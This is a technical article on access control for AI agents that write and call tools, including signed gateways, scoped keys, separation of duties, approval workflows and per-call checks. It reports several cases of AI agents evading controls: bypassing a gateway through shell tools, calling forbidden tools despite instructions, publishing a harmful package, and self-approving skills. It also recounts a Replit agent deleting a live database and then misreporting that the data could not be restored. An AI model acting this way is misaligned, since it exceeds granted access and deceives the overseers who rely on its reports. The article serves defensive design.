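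Each user signs their messages with a personal key, and the gateway uses the signature to identify who is instructing the agent. When the agent calls a tool, the gateway checks whether that user's role permits the tool and whether the arguments are acceptable. If both checks pass, it replaces the placeholder with the secret and forwards the call. Injected text falsely attributed to the owner has no effect on these checks because it is unsigned. By default, however, the gateway only returns a verdict and leaves the call to the agent's host, so the operator must turn on forwarding to keep secrets off the agent's machine.

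Kodathala tested 15 language models on eight attack scenarios, with five runs of each. Among the 14 models that completed all the scenarios, the share of scenarios in which a model attempted the dangerous call at least once ranged from 0 to 62 per cent. With the gateway in place, no dangerous call reached a tool. Kodathala acknowledges that this follows from the policy, which denied those tools to the caller. The more useful finding is that the result was the same for every model, however easily the attacks misled it.

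A second test used the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection. The gateway blocked all seven calls that would have served the attacker, but it also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 100 to 80 per cent. Both models had already resisted the attacks without the gateway, so on this benchmark the gateway reduced task completion and had no measurable benefit. It blocked the calls by enforcing a list of known payees, and any other program enforcing the same list would have blocked them too.

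None of these experiments tests the placeholders on their own. The argument for them is based on the design, because a machine that doesn't hold a key can't leak it. This seems sound, but nobody has yet measured how well the design works in daily use, and the evaluation comes from one author testing his own system.

The gateway also controls only the calls that go through it. In trials with two agent programs, the model bypassed the gateway by carrying out the sensitive action with the program's own shell, file and web tools. Kodathala recommends disabling those tools and cutting off the agent's other routes to the network. Placeholders help because a tool that bypasses the gateway can't get a key from it.

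Signatures wouldn't protect the office manager from an instruction in a supplier's note. The agent would read the note while working for the office manager, so the gateway would attribute the resulting call to the office manager. Only the rules about what the agent may do could stop the call.

### NVIDIA's three layers

NVIDIA's *Enterprise Tool Access Model* also keeps secrets out of the agent's process, in a proxy that makes the calls on the agent's behalf. An action needs the agreement of three independent layers:

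- *Network reach*: the agent's environment can connect to the service.
- *Service login*: the service's credentials are valid and have a suitable scope.
- *Action class*: the agent has permission for this kind of action on this service.

Suppose the agent uses `http` to cancel an invoice. The firewall permits `api.billing.example`, and the billing key is valid and covers cancellations, so the request passes the first two layers. The third layer blocks it because the agent has permission only to read. The only equivalent of this third layer in IronClaw's `http` tool is the approval prompt.

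This works only if the layers are independent. If all three took their settings from one permission file that the agent wrote, a single mistake could affect all of them. For `fetch_invoice`, the operator can set the firewall, the provider can restrict the key, and the host can restrict the methods within any limit the operator has set on requests.

NVIDIA also recommends that an agent have only a subset of its user's permissions and no authority of its own. The agent can usually read data without review if its inputs are trusted and a person uses the output, but changes and untrusted data require human review. Under this rule, `fetch_invoice` would need a review every month because the supplier's note is untrusted text. If nobody needs the note in the spreadsheet, leaving it out of the tool's output would be simpler. NVIDIA presents all this as guidance and gives no test results.

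The designs answer the three questions as follows:

| Design | Which secrets? | With which domains? | Does the tool see the value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment variables | all in the process | any it can reach | yes |
| IronClaw, WASM tool | those on the tool's list | those in both its mapping and its allowlist | no |
| IronClaw, built-in `http` | any mapped to the domain | those in any tool's mapping | no |
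| IronClaw, job in a container | those granted to the job | those the proxy permits | yes |
| aiAuthZ with forwarding | those named in an authorised call | those the gateway's policy permits | no |
| NVIDIA's proxy | those for services the policy covers | those on the network allowlist | no |

### Why the key itself needs limits

Injection stops a tool from copying a key, but the tool can still misuse the access the key provides. OpenClaw's proxy gives the agent a stand-in value and swaps in the real credential only in requests to a chosen domain. A thief gains little from the stand-in alone, but OpenClaw acknowledges that the agent can still misuse a service it has permission to use.

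The key's *scope*, the set of actions the provider accepts it for, limits misuse. The provider enforces the scope on its own computers, so it applies to every request made with the key, whether from `fetch_invoice`, the built-in `http`, a shell script or a thief's computer. No check on the agent's side covers all of these.

A short lifetime limits how long a stolen key works. The unofficial guide to IronClaw recommends replacing secrets at least every 90 days. If a thief is equally likely to copy the key on any day of that period, and nobody notices, the key works for another 45 days on average. For a key that lasts one day, the average is 12 hours.

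The expiry date has to be set with the provider. IronClaw can store an expiry date with a secret and will refuse to use the secret after that date, but the provider will still accept a stolen copy until the key expires or somebody cancels it there.

Giving each tool its own key also makes misuse easier to notice. IronClaw records when it last used each secret and how many times it has used it. If `fetch_invoice` has its own key and the firm receives thirty invoices a month, a count of 3,000 would be a warning. If five tools share a key, the same count could be normal, and it wouldn't show which tool was responsible.

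### A read-only key for fetch_invoice

Suppose the billing provider, which has so far issued only one kind of key, introduces read-only keys with an expiry date. On the day of the monthly job, the office manager creates one that lasts 24 hours and covers only invoices. They store it in IronClaw under the name `billing_key` and delete the old key, both in IronClaw and at the provider. The mapping stays the same, so the host adds the new key only to requests to `api.billing.example`.

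The table compares this with keeping the old key in an environment variable.

| Event | Old key in an environment variable | Read-only key added by the host |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to cancel an invoice | the provider cancels it | the provider refuses |
| An injected instruction asks for a new invoice from a false supplier | the provider creates it if the agent obeys | the provider refuses |
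| A shell command looks for the key in the environment | it finds the key and can send it anywhere | it finds nothing |
| A thief obtains the key in some other way | they can read, create, change and cancel invoices until someone notices | they can read invoices for up to 24 hours |
| A bug makes the tool read every invoice | the agent receives all of them | the agent receives all of them |

The last row is the same for both keys because the tool's purpose is to read invoices. The firm's invoices may contain prices and bank details. A read-only key doesn't keep these details confidential once the agent has them, so the firewall and the limits on `http` still have to.

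The office manager spends a few minutes each month creating a key. A program could do this instead, but it would need a credential that can issue keys. That credential is more valuable than the billing key, and the agent must not have access to it.

If the provider never offers read-only keys, the office manager can have somebody set up a small proxy on another machine. The proxy would hold the full key and forward only `GET` requests for invoices. `fetch_invoice` and `http` would both connect to the proxy, so neither the agent nor its host would hold a key that can cancel anything.

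## Stopping an agent from approving or publishing its own tool

The office manager has narrowed the permission file for `fetch_invoice` and replaced its key. If the agent could rewrite that file and approve the new version itself, the earlier checks would depend on the agent's judgement, and one misunderstanding or injected instruction could undo them.

### Separation of duties

Accounting has a long-standing rule against approving your own work, called *separation of duties*. In many firms, the clerk who enters a payment can't also authorise it, so a false payment goes through only if two people make the same mistake or conspire. Software teams do much the same when one programmer writes a change and another reviews it before release.

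An agent that writes a tool may not approve it. *Self-approval* means that an agent approves its own tool or causes someone or something else to approve it. This includes having a helper approve the tool, or changing a setting so that the tool no longer needs approval.

The rule is useful whatever the agent's motives, because a misreading or an injected instruction that affected the agent while it wrote a tool may also affect its review of that tool.

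Publishing needs the same rule, because a published tool reaches people who never saw the review. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. In one case, according to a press report in AI Incident Database's *Anthropic Research Model Reportedly Scanned 9,000 Targets and Compromised Real Company's Application* (2026), a model published a harmful package on PyPI, and 15 real systems ran its code. Willison (2026), who blogs about AI, notes that automated scanners removed the package an hour after publication, but it had already run by then.

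An agent can publish a tool through any outside account and network route it has, so the operator has to withhold those as well as the host's own publish command. An agent that builds software needs to download packages, so a reasonable compromise is a proxy that lets it fetch from a package index but not upload to it.

### Five states and who may change them

A gate can enforce the rule by giving every version of a tool a state. The agent is still working on a *draft*, and the host runs it only in a test sandbox. A *submitted* version can no longer be changed and is waiting for a decision. An *approved* version has passed review, and a *published* one is in the registry, where agents can call it. Agents can no longer call a *withdrawn* version, but the host keeps its files and history.

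| Move | Who may make it |
|---|---|
| create or edit a draft | the agent |
| draft to submitted | the agent |
| submitted back to draft | the reviewer, with a reason, or the agent if it wants to change something |
| submitted to approved | a reviewer who didn't write or edit this version |
| approved to published | the host, after checking that nothing has changed, or a person with publishing rights |
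| published to withdrawn | the operator or a reviewer |
| withdrawn to published | nobody directly, because the tool has to be submitted again |

It should be easy to reduce what agents can do and hard to extend it. Even so, the table doesn't let an agent withdraw a tool it has published, because other people may depend on it. The host should also keep the names of withdrawn tools and disabled built-in tools reserved.

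An edit to a published tool starts a new draft and leaves the published version unchanged. Many products combine approval and publication in one step, which is fine if that step checks that the files haven't changed since the review.

Someone also needs the power to withdraw a tool, or a whole model, at short notice. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a long-running model after failures that its existing evaluations hadn't captured. The company restored limited access after adding monitoring and giving users more control.

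### Review in Merge's Agent Handler and at GitLab

Agent Handler, a product that gives a company's agents access to tools and skills, follows most of these rules. According to Merge's *Reviewing submissions*, an employee with the `manage_own_skills` permission can write and submit a skill but can't review any submissions. An admin with `manage_skills` decides whether to publish the skill, and agents can't see it until it's published.

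When an admin approves a submission, Agent Handler publishes exactly that version, gives it the next version number, and records the reviewer and the time. A rejected version stays in the history. The admin's reason is the only feedback its author gets, so Merge advises admins always to write one.

Authors can also submit a revision of a live skill. Agents keep using the published version until an admin approves the new one, which removes much of the pressure to approve it quickly.

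The separation is weaker for admins, who can submit, review and publish. Merge doesn't mention requiring a second admin to review an admin's own skill. An agent using an admin's account might therefore be able to do all three, so the account an agent uses should have `manage_own_skills` at most.

Employees can also publish a skill without review if only they can use it. Merge's reason is that "there is nobody else to protect". That makes sense when the employee wrote the skill. But if an agent wrote it under the employee's account, the employee may need protection from it, because the skill can act on their email and files.

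GitLab, a software company, has a similar policy. Under the *Governance posture* page of its public handbook, any employee can build skills and agents and share them with colleagues, but a version becomes official only after its owner has accepted it and someone has reviewed it. GitLab uses Glean, a workplace AI product whose default settings fit this policy. Members can create agents and share them with individual teammates, but can't publish them or share them with the whole company.

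GitLab manages skills kept in a code repository with the tools it already uses for code. A file called CODEOWNERS lists who is responsible for which files, and the review takes place in a *merge request*, a proposal to add a change to the shared version. GitLab considers this its only arrangement in which the tools enforce ownership. In Claude, it has no technical way to restrict a skill to one department, so it relies on the skill's owner to decide who should have it.

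GitLab wrote this policy for people, but an agent that uses an employee's login looks like that employee. If the agent can edit CODEOWNERS or use a listed owner's account to accept a merge request, the review doesn't separate the tool's author from its approver. Sharing between colleagues also needs monitoring, because a useful skill can spread through a whole company without becoming official.

### Tools that both propose and approve

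CoWork OS, a desktop program for running agents, has a tool called `skill_proposal` that lets an agent both write proposals for new skills and approve them. According to the tool's own description, quoted in PolicyLayer's *skill_proposal*, an entry in a security company's registry of agent tools, it can create proposals for new skills, list them, evaluate drafts, and approve or reject them. A March 2026 copy of the CoWork OS README also lists "create, list, approve, reject".

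A person may still have to confirm the agent's approval. According to the CoWork OS README, when a way of working has succeeded three or more times, the program drafts a skill and sends it through an admin approval workflow. The tool's description doesn't make clear whether the agent's own approvals also go through that workflow. CoWork OS also has an Autonomous mode that approves actions automatically. An operator can test this by asking the agent to propose and then approve a harmless skill, once in normal mode and once in Autonomous mode, and checking whether a confirmation prompt appears.

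PolicyLayer rates the tool as medium risk, partly because "approval gates limit autonomous harm". This reasoning is circular if the agent can operate the gate. The registry recommends only limiting how often the agent can call the tool, which doesn't help when the agent needs just one approval. Requiring a person to approve each call would be better, and PolicyLayer's own product supports this.

CoWork OS also has a tool that updates existing skills, according to PolicyLayer's *skill_update*. Unless those updates go through the same review, a skill could pass review as a harmless draft and be changed later. Approval is also offered as a tool elsewhere. Glama's *approve proposal*, from a directory of agent tools, describes one that approves a pending change to a skill and writes it into the skill's file. The directory gives this tool full marks for how clearly its description explains its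 purpose, but that score doesn't cover the tool's design.

Local Approvals, a skill on the ClawHub marketplace, is meant to add an approval step to an agent that has none. ClawHub's scanner examined the skill's files on 10 May 2026 and issued a warning. According to ClawHub's *Local Approvals* (2026), an agent that can run the skill could approve its own pending request or have a category of future requests approved automatically. Category approvals have no expiry date, and a category can be as broad as "network".

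The skill's records are also unreliable. Whoever calls the approve command supplies the reviewer's name. If they leave it out, the skill enters "user", so an agent's approval would look like the user's. The command for viewing past decisions reads a list that the approval code doesn't appear to update, so it may show no history. The scanner didn't run the skill, so these findings come only from its text and code.

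ClawHub recommends separating the commands an agent may call, such as requesting approval, from those only a person may use. It also recommends tying each approval to a real user session. A host should take the reviewer's identity from the login, never from a field in the request.

### OpenClaw's changing defaults

OpenClaw has had both kinds of design within a few months. When the agent writes a skill, OpenClaw's Skill Workshop stores it as a *proposal*, which has no effect until someone *applies* it. In a version from June 2026, a proposal could be pending, applied, rejected, quarantined, or stale, meaning that the skill it was meant to change had since changed. The agent could apply its own proposal, but by default the user had to confirm this in a prompt.

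Later releases loosened the default:

| Release or date | How an agent-written skill takes effect by default | Does the user get a prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | the agent or a person applies a proposal | yes, if the agent applies it |
| July 2026 | the agent or a person applies a proposal | no, unless the operator turns the prompt on |
| 2026.10.4 | a background review edits the agent's skills directly | no |
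| 2026.10.10 beta | changes take effect immediately, and the user can undo them | no |

The last two rows come from ClawDocs' *Skill Workshop*, an unofficial guide. It recommends that users of version 2026.10.4 look through the saved skills now and then, especially if the agent handles email, money or a shell. According to the guide, the beta removes proposals, but OpenClaw's own documentation lists a `propose` mode under a newer setting. An operator who depends on proposals should check that the mode is available after each upgrade.

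The makers made the change because an agent that has to wait for permission to remember each lesson learns slowly, and most lessons are harmless. But an undo button restores only the skill's text. It can't recall an email that the agent sent while following the skill, and it helps only if the user notices that the skill changed. In May 2026, OpenClaw recommended starting with pending approval and applying changes automatically only in trusted personal setups, not in shared ones or those with a lot of hostile input. The office manager's agent reads text from suppliers every month, so the May advice still seems right for it.

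### What the ban also has to cover

Banning the approve command does little if the agent can make the same changes another way, most obviously by editing the permission file. The agent may write the first draft, but once the tool is published, the host should read the approved copy from a location where the agent's process can't write. The pkg.go.dev documentation for *bolt-cowork*, a small agent program, lists its MCP server permission file as a protected path. If one rule in that file allows a tool and another denies it, the denial applies.

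The approval rules need the same protection. In Hermes Agent, the write-approval setting and the list of trusted projects are in the ordinary configuration file. According to Nous Research, Hermes also keeps skill changes that are waiting for approval in a folder beside its other data. If the agent can write to that folder, it could edit a submitted change before a person reads it. CODEOWNERS, the approved categories and the list of reviewers belong in the same protected area.

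If a host automatically loads skills from a folder, an agent that can write to that folder can publish its own skills. Hermes lets an operator redirect new agent-written skills to a shared folder, such as one that serves a fleet of agents. Write approval is off by default, and while it is off, a skill that one agent saves there can reach all the others without anyone deciding to publish it. Nous Research also warns that external skill folders are not write-protected, so the agent can change shared skills in any such folder that Hermes's process can write to. Operating system file permissions can prevent both problems.

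An agent's private copy of a skill can also override an approved one. When two skills have the same name, Hermes uses the one in the agent's local folder instead of the one in an outside folder. The agent may therefore use a version it wrote itself, even if someone has reviewed the team's shared skill. Hermes logs the unused copy as shadowed, so an auditor can look for this.

Subagents and background jobs are harder to control because they often run under the main agent's identity. OpenClaw's background review inherits the permissions and shell approvals of the conversation it started from. If the host treats this review as independent because it runs in a separate process, the agent is in effect approving its own work. The gate should compare the account that wrote a version with the account that approves it, and count an agent, its subagents and its scheduled jobs as one author.

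An earlier version of OpenClaw's background review was safer. According to OpenClaw's *Self-learning*, it could create proposals but had no access to the actions that apply or reject them, even when the operator had turned off approval prompts for the main agent. Withholding such actions from a model is more reliable than telling it not to use them.

In ordinary conversations, OpenClaw's agents are supposed to change skills only through the Workshop's tool. But OpenClaw's *Proposal content, support files, and the agent tool* calls this rule "advisory and prompt-enforced" and says a hard guard isn't currently possible at that point in the program. An operator who wants a hard guard has to remove write access to the folder.

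Instructions alone can fail to stop an agent from making forbidden changes. UT Austin's lecture slides *Authorization you build* describe how, in July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit erased a live database despite repeated instructions not to change anything. The database held records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. The agent then wrongly reported that nobody could restore the data. It had a credential that worked on the live system, and no code checked whether the freeze on changes was in force.

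### The operator's ceiling

Even an honest reviewer can miss an overly broad request. An operator can limit the damage by setting a *ceiling*, which is the most that any tool of a certain kind may have. A tool then gets only what its permission file requests and the ceiling allows. In the notation of sets:

granted = requested ∩ allowed

Suppose the office manager sets a ceiling for all tools the agent writes for the billing provider, and the agent submits its original, overly broad file.

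| | The agent requests | The ceiling allows | The tool gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | `api.billing.example` | `api.billing.example`, `rates.example` | `api.billing.example` |
| Path | anything under `/v1/` | anything under `/v1/invoices/` | anything under `/v1/invoices/` |
| Methods | all | `GET` | `GET` |
| Secrets | `billing_key` | `billing_key` | `billing_key` |
| Agent's workspace | nothing | reading | nothing |

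The ceiling would allow the tool access to exchange rates and the workspace, but it gets neither because it didn't request them. It did request refunds and deletion, but it doesn't get those either, because no reviewer can approve more than the ceiling allows. This limits the harm a careless approval can do.

The host should store the intersection at the time of approval. Suppose it instead stores only the agent's request and recomputes the intersection whenever the tool runs. If the office manager later adds `POST` to the ceiling so that a new tool can record payments, `fetch_invoice`, which requested all methods, would also gain `POST` without a review or any change to its own files.

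If a tool's file requests too many permissions, it is better for the host to return it to the agent and ask for a narrower one than to trim the request silently. After a silent trim, the tool may fail on a call that its author thought was allowed. Returning the file also lets the reviewer see one that matches the permissions the tool will get.

The operator should keep the ceiling where the agent can't edit it. Otherwise, the agent can set both inputs to the formula and get whatever result it wants. A missing ceiling should count as one that permits nothing, so that a deleted file or misspelt filename blocks new tools instead of removing all their limits.

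### Approving one exact version

An approval should apply only to the version of the files that the reviewer read. The lecture slides from UT Austin show how to do this by tying the approval to a content hash of the files. The approval record contains the hash, the identity of the logged-in approver, the time of approval, an expiry time and a random number that the host accepts only once. In the slides' example, the approval expires after 15 minutes.

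The same method works for publishing a tool:

1. When the agent submits the tool, the host copies the files to a place where the agent can't change them, and computes their hash.
2. The reviewer sees those copies and approves them. The host stores the approval record.
3. Just before publishing, the host computes the hash again. If it differs, or if the approval has expired, the host refuses.
4. The host publishes the tool and marks the approval as used.

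The expiry time applies only to publishing, so a published tool keeps working after the 15 minutes are up. Each approval can be used only once, so if someone withdraws version 1 because of a fault, nobody can republish it with the old approval.

The hash has to cover everything that affects what the tool does. For `fetch_invoice`, that means the Rust code, the permission file, the description the model will read, and the exact versions of any outside code. The reviewer reads the Rust code, but the host runs WebAssembly compiled from it. If the agent supplies the compiled file, it may have been built from different code. The host should therefore compile the approved code itself and record the compiled file's hash too.

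An update also needs a hash of the version it replaces. In OpenClaw, a proposal to change a skill records the hash of the live version and becomes stale if that version changes before anyone applies the proposal. Without this check, a reviewer could approve one edit while another was going live, and nobody would have read the two together. OpenClaw also scans the proposal again when someone applies it, but only critical findings and literal credentials block the change.

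As the skills.sh campaign showed, a hash doesn't cover pages elsewhere on the web. It also can't show that the approver read anything.

### What a reviewer of fetch_invoice should see

When OpenClaw asks a user to approve a proposal, the prompt shows the proposal's number, the skill it would change, a description, the number of supporting files and the size of the text. The agent may have written the description, which is limited to 160 bytes, so a user could answer the prompt without learning what the skill does. OpenClaw's control panel is more useful because reviewers can open the supporting files and see what changed.

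For `fetch_invoice`, the office manager needs about one screen:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tool and author | `fetch_invoice`, written by the agent, first version |
| Description that the model will read | "Reads one invoice and returns its amount, due date and supplier's note." |
| Web access | may read addresses under `https://api.billing.example/v1/invoices/` |
| Requested but refused | all other addresses under `/v1/`, and creating, changing or deleting anything |
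| Credential | `billing_key`, which can only read invoices and expires in 24 hours |
| Effect on other tools | the built-in `http` could also use `billing_key` |
| Text from outsiders | the supplier's note |
| Other tools it can call | none |
| Scan and test run | no findings, and contacted only `api.billing.example` |
| Who can use it | this agent only |
| Exact version | hash beginning `7c41e9`, with links to the code and permission file |

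The host should fill in this screen from the files and its own records. If the agent wrote the summary, the reviewer would be judging the agent's account of its work. The screen includes one entry in the agent's words, the tool description, because the model will act on it.

Most of the entries make sense to someone who can't read Rust. The office manager may wonder why the tool returns the supplier's note, since the spreadsheet has no column for it. They reject the version and give that as the reason. The agent removes the note and resubmits the tool with a new hash. The second screen shows the removed field as the only change, and the office manager approves the new version.

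If the tool could cancel invoices, it would need more than one approval. The slides from UT Austin grade actions by severity and reversibility, and recommend two approvers for anything destructive. In a firm this small, the second approver might be the owner.

### Whether a second model may approve

A person can't review every small change an agent makes, so another model is an appealing reviewer because it is fast and reads the whole file each time. Claude Code's auto mode already works this way for single actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), Claude makes permission decisions for the user, and safeguards check each action before it runs. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier may still allow some risky actions, for example when the user's intent is unclear, and may block some harmless ones.

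Separation of duties works because two reviewers rarely make the same mistake. Suppose a person misses 30 per cent of bad tools and a model misses 20 per cent. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 6 per cent of bad tools get past both. If every tool that misleads the model also misleads the person, 20 per cent get past both, and the person adds nothing. Two copies of the same model are likely to be closer to the second case, especially if both read the same injected text.

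The reviewer's instructions matter as much as the model. Agent Skills' *Proposal Reviewer* tells a reviewing agent to have a "bias for action" and approve a proposal if the file it concerns exists and the task seems safe, on the grounds that a failed clean-up does less harm than stalled work. That rule may be reasonable for this agent, which handles only two kinds of proposal. Under *Proposal Execution*, from the same collection, the agents that write proposals can't carry them out until a person or reviewer has approved them. But a reviewer with a bias for action would be a poor choice for a tool with a billing key.

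A host also needs a rule for what happens when an automated reviewer fails. OpenClaw lets plugins review a proposal and return "pass", "revise" or "block", but only a completed "block" stops the proposal. If the plugin crashes, the proposal can still go ahead. This keeps a faulty plugin from blocking all work, but for a tool with a credential, a missing result should count as a "block".

It seems sensible to let a second model reject any tool but approve only those that add no access. A skill that records how the firm formats its spreadsheets could go live on the model's approval if it contains no scripts and only one agent uses it. For `fetch_invoice`, the model could point out the unused supplier's note and leave the decision to the office manager. The second model should run under its own account, without tools, and read the tool's files rather than the agent's arguments for approving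 them.

### Whether people approve too readily

Human reviewers get tired, and those who see a prompt fifty times a day learn to click "yes". By default, Claude Code requires approval before every file change and shell command. Anthropic offers auto mode as a safer alternative to skipping all permission checks, which suggests that enough users were turning the prompts off to justify one. Little published work seems to measure how often people or models wrongly approve a tool that an agent wrote, so the case for any particular review screen rests mostly on reasoning.

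Some products make careless approval easy. CoWork OS advertises agent-drafted skills that a user can approve with one click. In Hermes, a single command can approve every pending skill change. Nous Research notes that Hermes shortens the before-and-after comparison it sends to messaging apps, so a user who approves from a phone may not have seen the whole change. The full text is available on the computer, and a stricter host would accept approvals only from a screen that had shown all of it.

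The best remedy is probably to ask the office manager for approval less often. If the ceiling excludes dangerous requests and harmless formatting skills don't need human approval, the office manager might review only one or two tools a month and can spend ten minutes on each. The host should also treat silence as a refusal. When OpenClaw's approval prompt expires without an answer, the proposal stays pending, and the office manager can decide later.

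## Enforcing the rules at each call and testing the gate

The office manager has approved one exact version of `fetch_invoice`, and the host has published it. The agent may call it for years, and much of what the reviewer checked can change over that time. The office manager may withdraw the tool or narrow the ceiling, and a conversation that began earlier may still have the old list of tools. The host therefore has to apply the rules again each time the model requests a call.

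*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a survey of access control for agents, places this check between the model's request and the outside service. A refusal at that point works even if the model has been misled. The survey also counts reads as calls that need authorisation. This makes sense for `fetch_invoice`, because the invoices it reads may contain bank details.

### What models do when they can see a forbidden tool

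A host could leave the decision to the model by listing every tool and saying in the prompt which ones it is not allowed to use. Uppala (2026) measured how well this works in *Prompts Don't Protect*, using three models that each acted as an agent with one area of work, such as customer records or messaging. The models were given 200 tasks that called for a tool from another area, such as payments or user accounts. In one task, an agent for customer records was asked to update a client's details and charge their card for a renewal. Other tasks only hinted at the forbidden step, or claimed that someone senior had authorised it.

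| What the model received | Share of tasks in which it called a forbidden tool |
|---|---|
| all the tools, with no guidance | 48.5 to 68.5 per cent, depending on the model |
| all the tools, a list of the permitted ones and an order not to call any others | 4 to 37 per cent |
| only the permitted tools | 0 per cent |

Models explicitly told not to use forbidden tools still chose them in 4 to 37 per cent of scenarios, as the second row shows. The paper's abstract mistakenly gives the rate as 48 to 68 per cent "even when explicitly instructed not to", and *How developers secure AI agent access to APIs* (Naik, 2026) repeats the mistake.

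Even the lowest of these rates is too high for a security limit. An agent that met one such task a week and disobeyed 4 per cent of the time, independently each week, would have an 88 per cent chance of making at least one forbidden call within a year. More capable models weren't reliably more obedient. Tasks involving claims of special authority were the most dangerous, with forbidden calls in up to 96 per cent of cases.

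For the last row, Uppala put a proxy between the model and its tools. The proxy removes forbidden tools from the list before the model receives it and, according to Naik, also verifies each call. Filtering the list took a median of about 1.5 milliseconds on a single machine. Naik gives 1.72 milliseconds, apparently from an earlier version of Uppala's paper.

The zero follows from the design, as Uppala acknowledges, so it confirms that the proxy worked but doesn't show how models behave. Uppala also wrote the tasks to tempt the models, so the other percentages don't predict how often an agent goes wrong in ordinary work. The proxy depends on a label that assigns each tool to an area, and an agent that could label its own tools might label a payment tool as a customer records tool. Hiding tools also doesn't stop an agent from misusing a tool it is supposed to have.

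For the office manager, the host should hide the built-in `http` tool from the model during the monthly job, because the tool could use the billing key. The host should also refuse any calls to `http` in that time, because the name may still appear in a saved skill or an earlier conversation.

The command-line version of GitHub Copilot, a coding agent, has separate settings for these two steps. According to GitHub's *allowing tools*, an operator can restrict which tools are available to the model, and can allow or deny particular tools. To restrict availability, the operator lists either the available tools or the excluded ones. If an operator supplies both lists, the program ignores the exclusions, so anyone relying on an exclusion should check that it takes effect.

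### A closed list of tools for each server

A typical host gives the model every tool that an MCP server advertises. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes a stricter arrangement. Metere's company makes Enclawed, a hardened version of an open agent program, and wanted its agent to use Google's Gmail server without getting any tool that could delete a mailbox.

Enclawed makes these checks before every call:

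- The server must have an entry in the host's own registry.
- The tool must be on a closed list that the host keeps for that server, whatever the server itself advertises.
- The server must pass a *clearance* check, which establishes how sensitive the data it handles may be.

For the clearance check, the server publishes a short signed document giving its level. The host verifies the signature against a fixed set of trusted keys, confirms that the signer may vouch for that level, and compares the level with the one the job requires. Enclawed repeats the check at each call, so a server can't stay connected indefinitely after passing once. The strict edition blocks a server that fails the check, while the open edition gives a warning and lets the host decide whether to proceed.

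Google doesn't publish such a document, so for Gmail, Enclawed relies on its own signed extension, which names the server and the permitted tools. Most of the protection in this case, which prompted the design, therefore comes from the list of tools.

Metere tested the list with 31 altered or invented tool names, and the host refused them all and sent nothing over the network. The host also refused 27,025 more names generated by a small language model, but this larger test adds little because the host accepts only exact matches and treats every other name the same way. The tests of the signed documents were more useful. They exposed a weakness in how an earlier version tied a document to its server, and Metere fixed it.

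The design controls which server the agent uses and which tool names it may call, but not what a tool does. If Google changed the behaviour of a permitted tool, the name would still match. Metere leaves detecting such changes to separate monitoring. A way to cancel a compromised signing key quickly is still future work.

If the billing provider ever offered its own MCP server, the office manager could use a closed list to permit only the tool that reads an invoice.

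### Allow, ask or refuse

Even if a tool is acceptable in general, some calls to it may still need a person's consent. Programs differ in how they decide which calls need it, and the differences matter most for a new tool that nobody has written a rule for.

GitLab's *Agent tool governance* describes a beta feature with three modes. *Always Allow* runs the tool without asking, *Always Ask* asks the user to approve or reject it, and *Always Deny* hides it from the agent. By default, GitLab allows tools that read and asks about tools that write or delete. A project can tighten its group's rules but not loosen them. If the service that looks up the rules keeps failing, the agent gets no tools.

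But GitLab also states that a tool with no rule at any level defaults to Always Allow. If nobody has classified a new tool as one that writes or deletes, it might run without a prompt. For `fetch_invoice`, the host should derive the category from the methods in the approved permission file rather than from the tool's description, which the agent wrote.

IronClaw 0.24.0 has three approval levels. `Never` requires no approval, `UnlessAutoApproved` lets the user waive the prompt for the session, and `Always` means the host prompts the user every time. The level can depend on the arguments, so a shell command that lists files can run without approval while one that deletes them triggers a prompt. The default is `Never`, on the grounds that most tools run in a sandbox.

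Unattended jobs work differently because nobody is there to answer a prompt. IronClaw gives each background job a set of permitted tool names and blocks all other tools. Within that set, it ignores approval levels, so a tool marked `Always` runs without a prompt. IronClaw also keeps a list of tools barred from unattended runs. An auditor should check how the host builds the permitted set. If it takes every registered tool and removes the barred ones, a tool the agent has just written could run unattended.

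Inspect is the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) program for testing AI models. According to AISI's *Tool Approval*, a person can approve a call, reject it or terminate the run. Rules can apply to particular arguments as well as whole tools, so a rule can cover mouse clicks but not screenshots. When approval is on, Inspect rejects any call that no rule covers. It also refuses to use remote MCP servers whose tools the model's provider would call directly, because it couldn't check those calls.

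Inspect treats a plain name in a rule as a prefix, so a rule that automatically approves `fetch_invoice` would also approve a later tool called `fetch_invoice_and_pay`. Using a tool's full name keeps allow rules safe in other programs, but it is not enough in Inspect.

| Program | Choices | A tool that no rule covers | What an auditor should check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | allow, ask or deny | runs without a prompt | whether somebody classifies each new tool |
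| IronClaw 0.24.0 | never ask, ask unless waived, always ask | runs without a prompt, but not in an unattended job | which tools each unattended job may use |
| Inspect | approve, reject or terminate | Inspect rejects the call | whether a rule also matches longer names |

Inspect's default is the safest for agent-written tools, but it suits a test lab better than an office, where people would soon add a rule that approves everything.

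A higher-ranking control can also cancel a deny rule. In Azure SRE Agent, administrators can add *hooks*, which are scripts or models that judge a call in context. According to Microsoft, a hook that returns "allow" overrides even a global deny rule. The program logs each override and lets only administrators create hooks, but an auditor who reads only the deny rules would miss these exceptions.

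### What the log should contain

A log lets the operator find out which rule decided a call, and whether the call then ran. Naik recommends recording the decision and the version of the rules along with the request. For a refused attempt to delete an invoice, an entry could look like this:

```json
{
    "time": "2026-11-02T09:14:05Z",
    "agent": "bookkeeping",
    "tool": "fetch_invoice",
    "tool_version": "b20f6d",
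    "request": "DELETE api.billing.example/v1/invoices/1042",
    "decision": "refused",
    "reason": "method_not_allowed",
    "rules_version": 12,
    "executed": false
}
```

The last field is necessary because approval and execution are separate events. For some outside agents that Inspect supervises, an approval in the log means only that Inspect permitted the call, which may never have run. The log also omits approvals by Inspect's automatic approver for those agents, so an agent could make many calls that don't appear there as approvals.

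IronClaw logs a risk level with every call. The shell tool sets its level based on the command, but a tool that sets no level defaults to low risk. A new tool that cancels invoices could therefore appear in the log as low risk, and someone searching only for high-risk calls would miss it.

Naik also advises keeping the exact request and response. That helps when something goes wrong, but for `fetch_invoice` it would fill the log with suppliers' prices and bank details. The office manager needs only the invoice number and the outcome. If a tool marks a parameter as sensitive, IronClaw replaces its value with "[REDACTED]" before it reaches the log or the approval screen.

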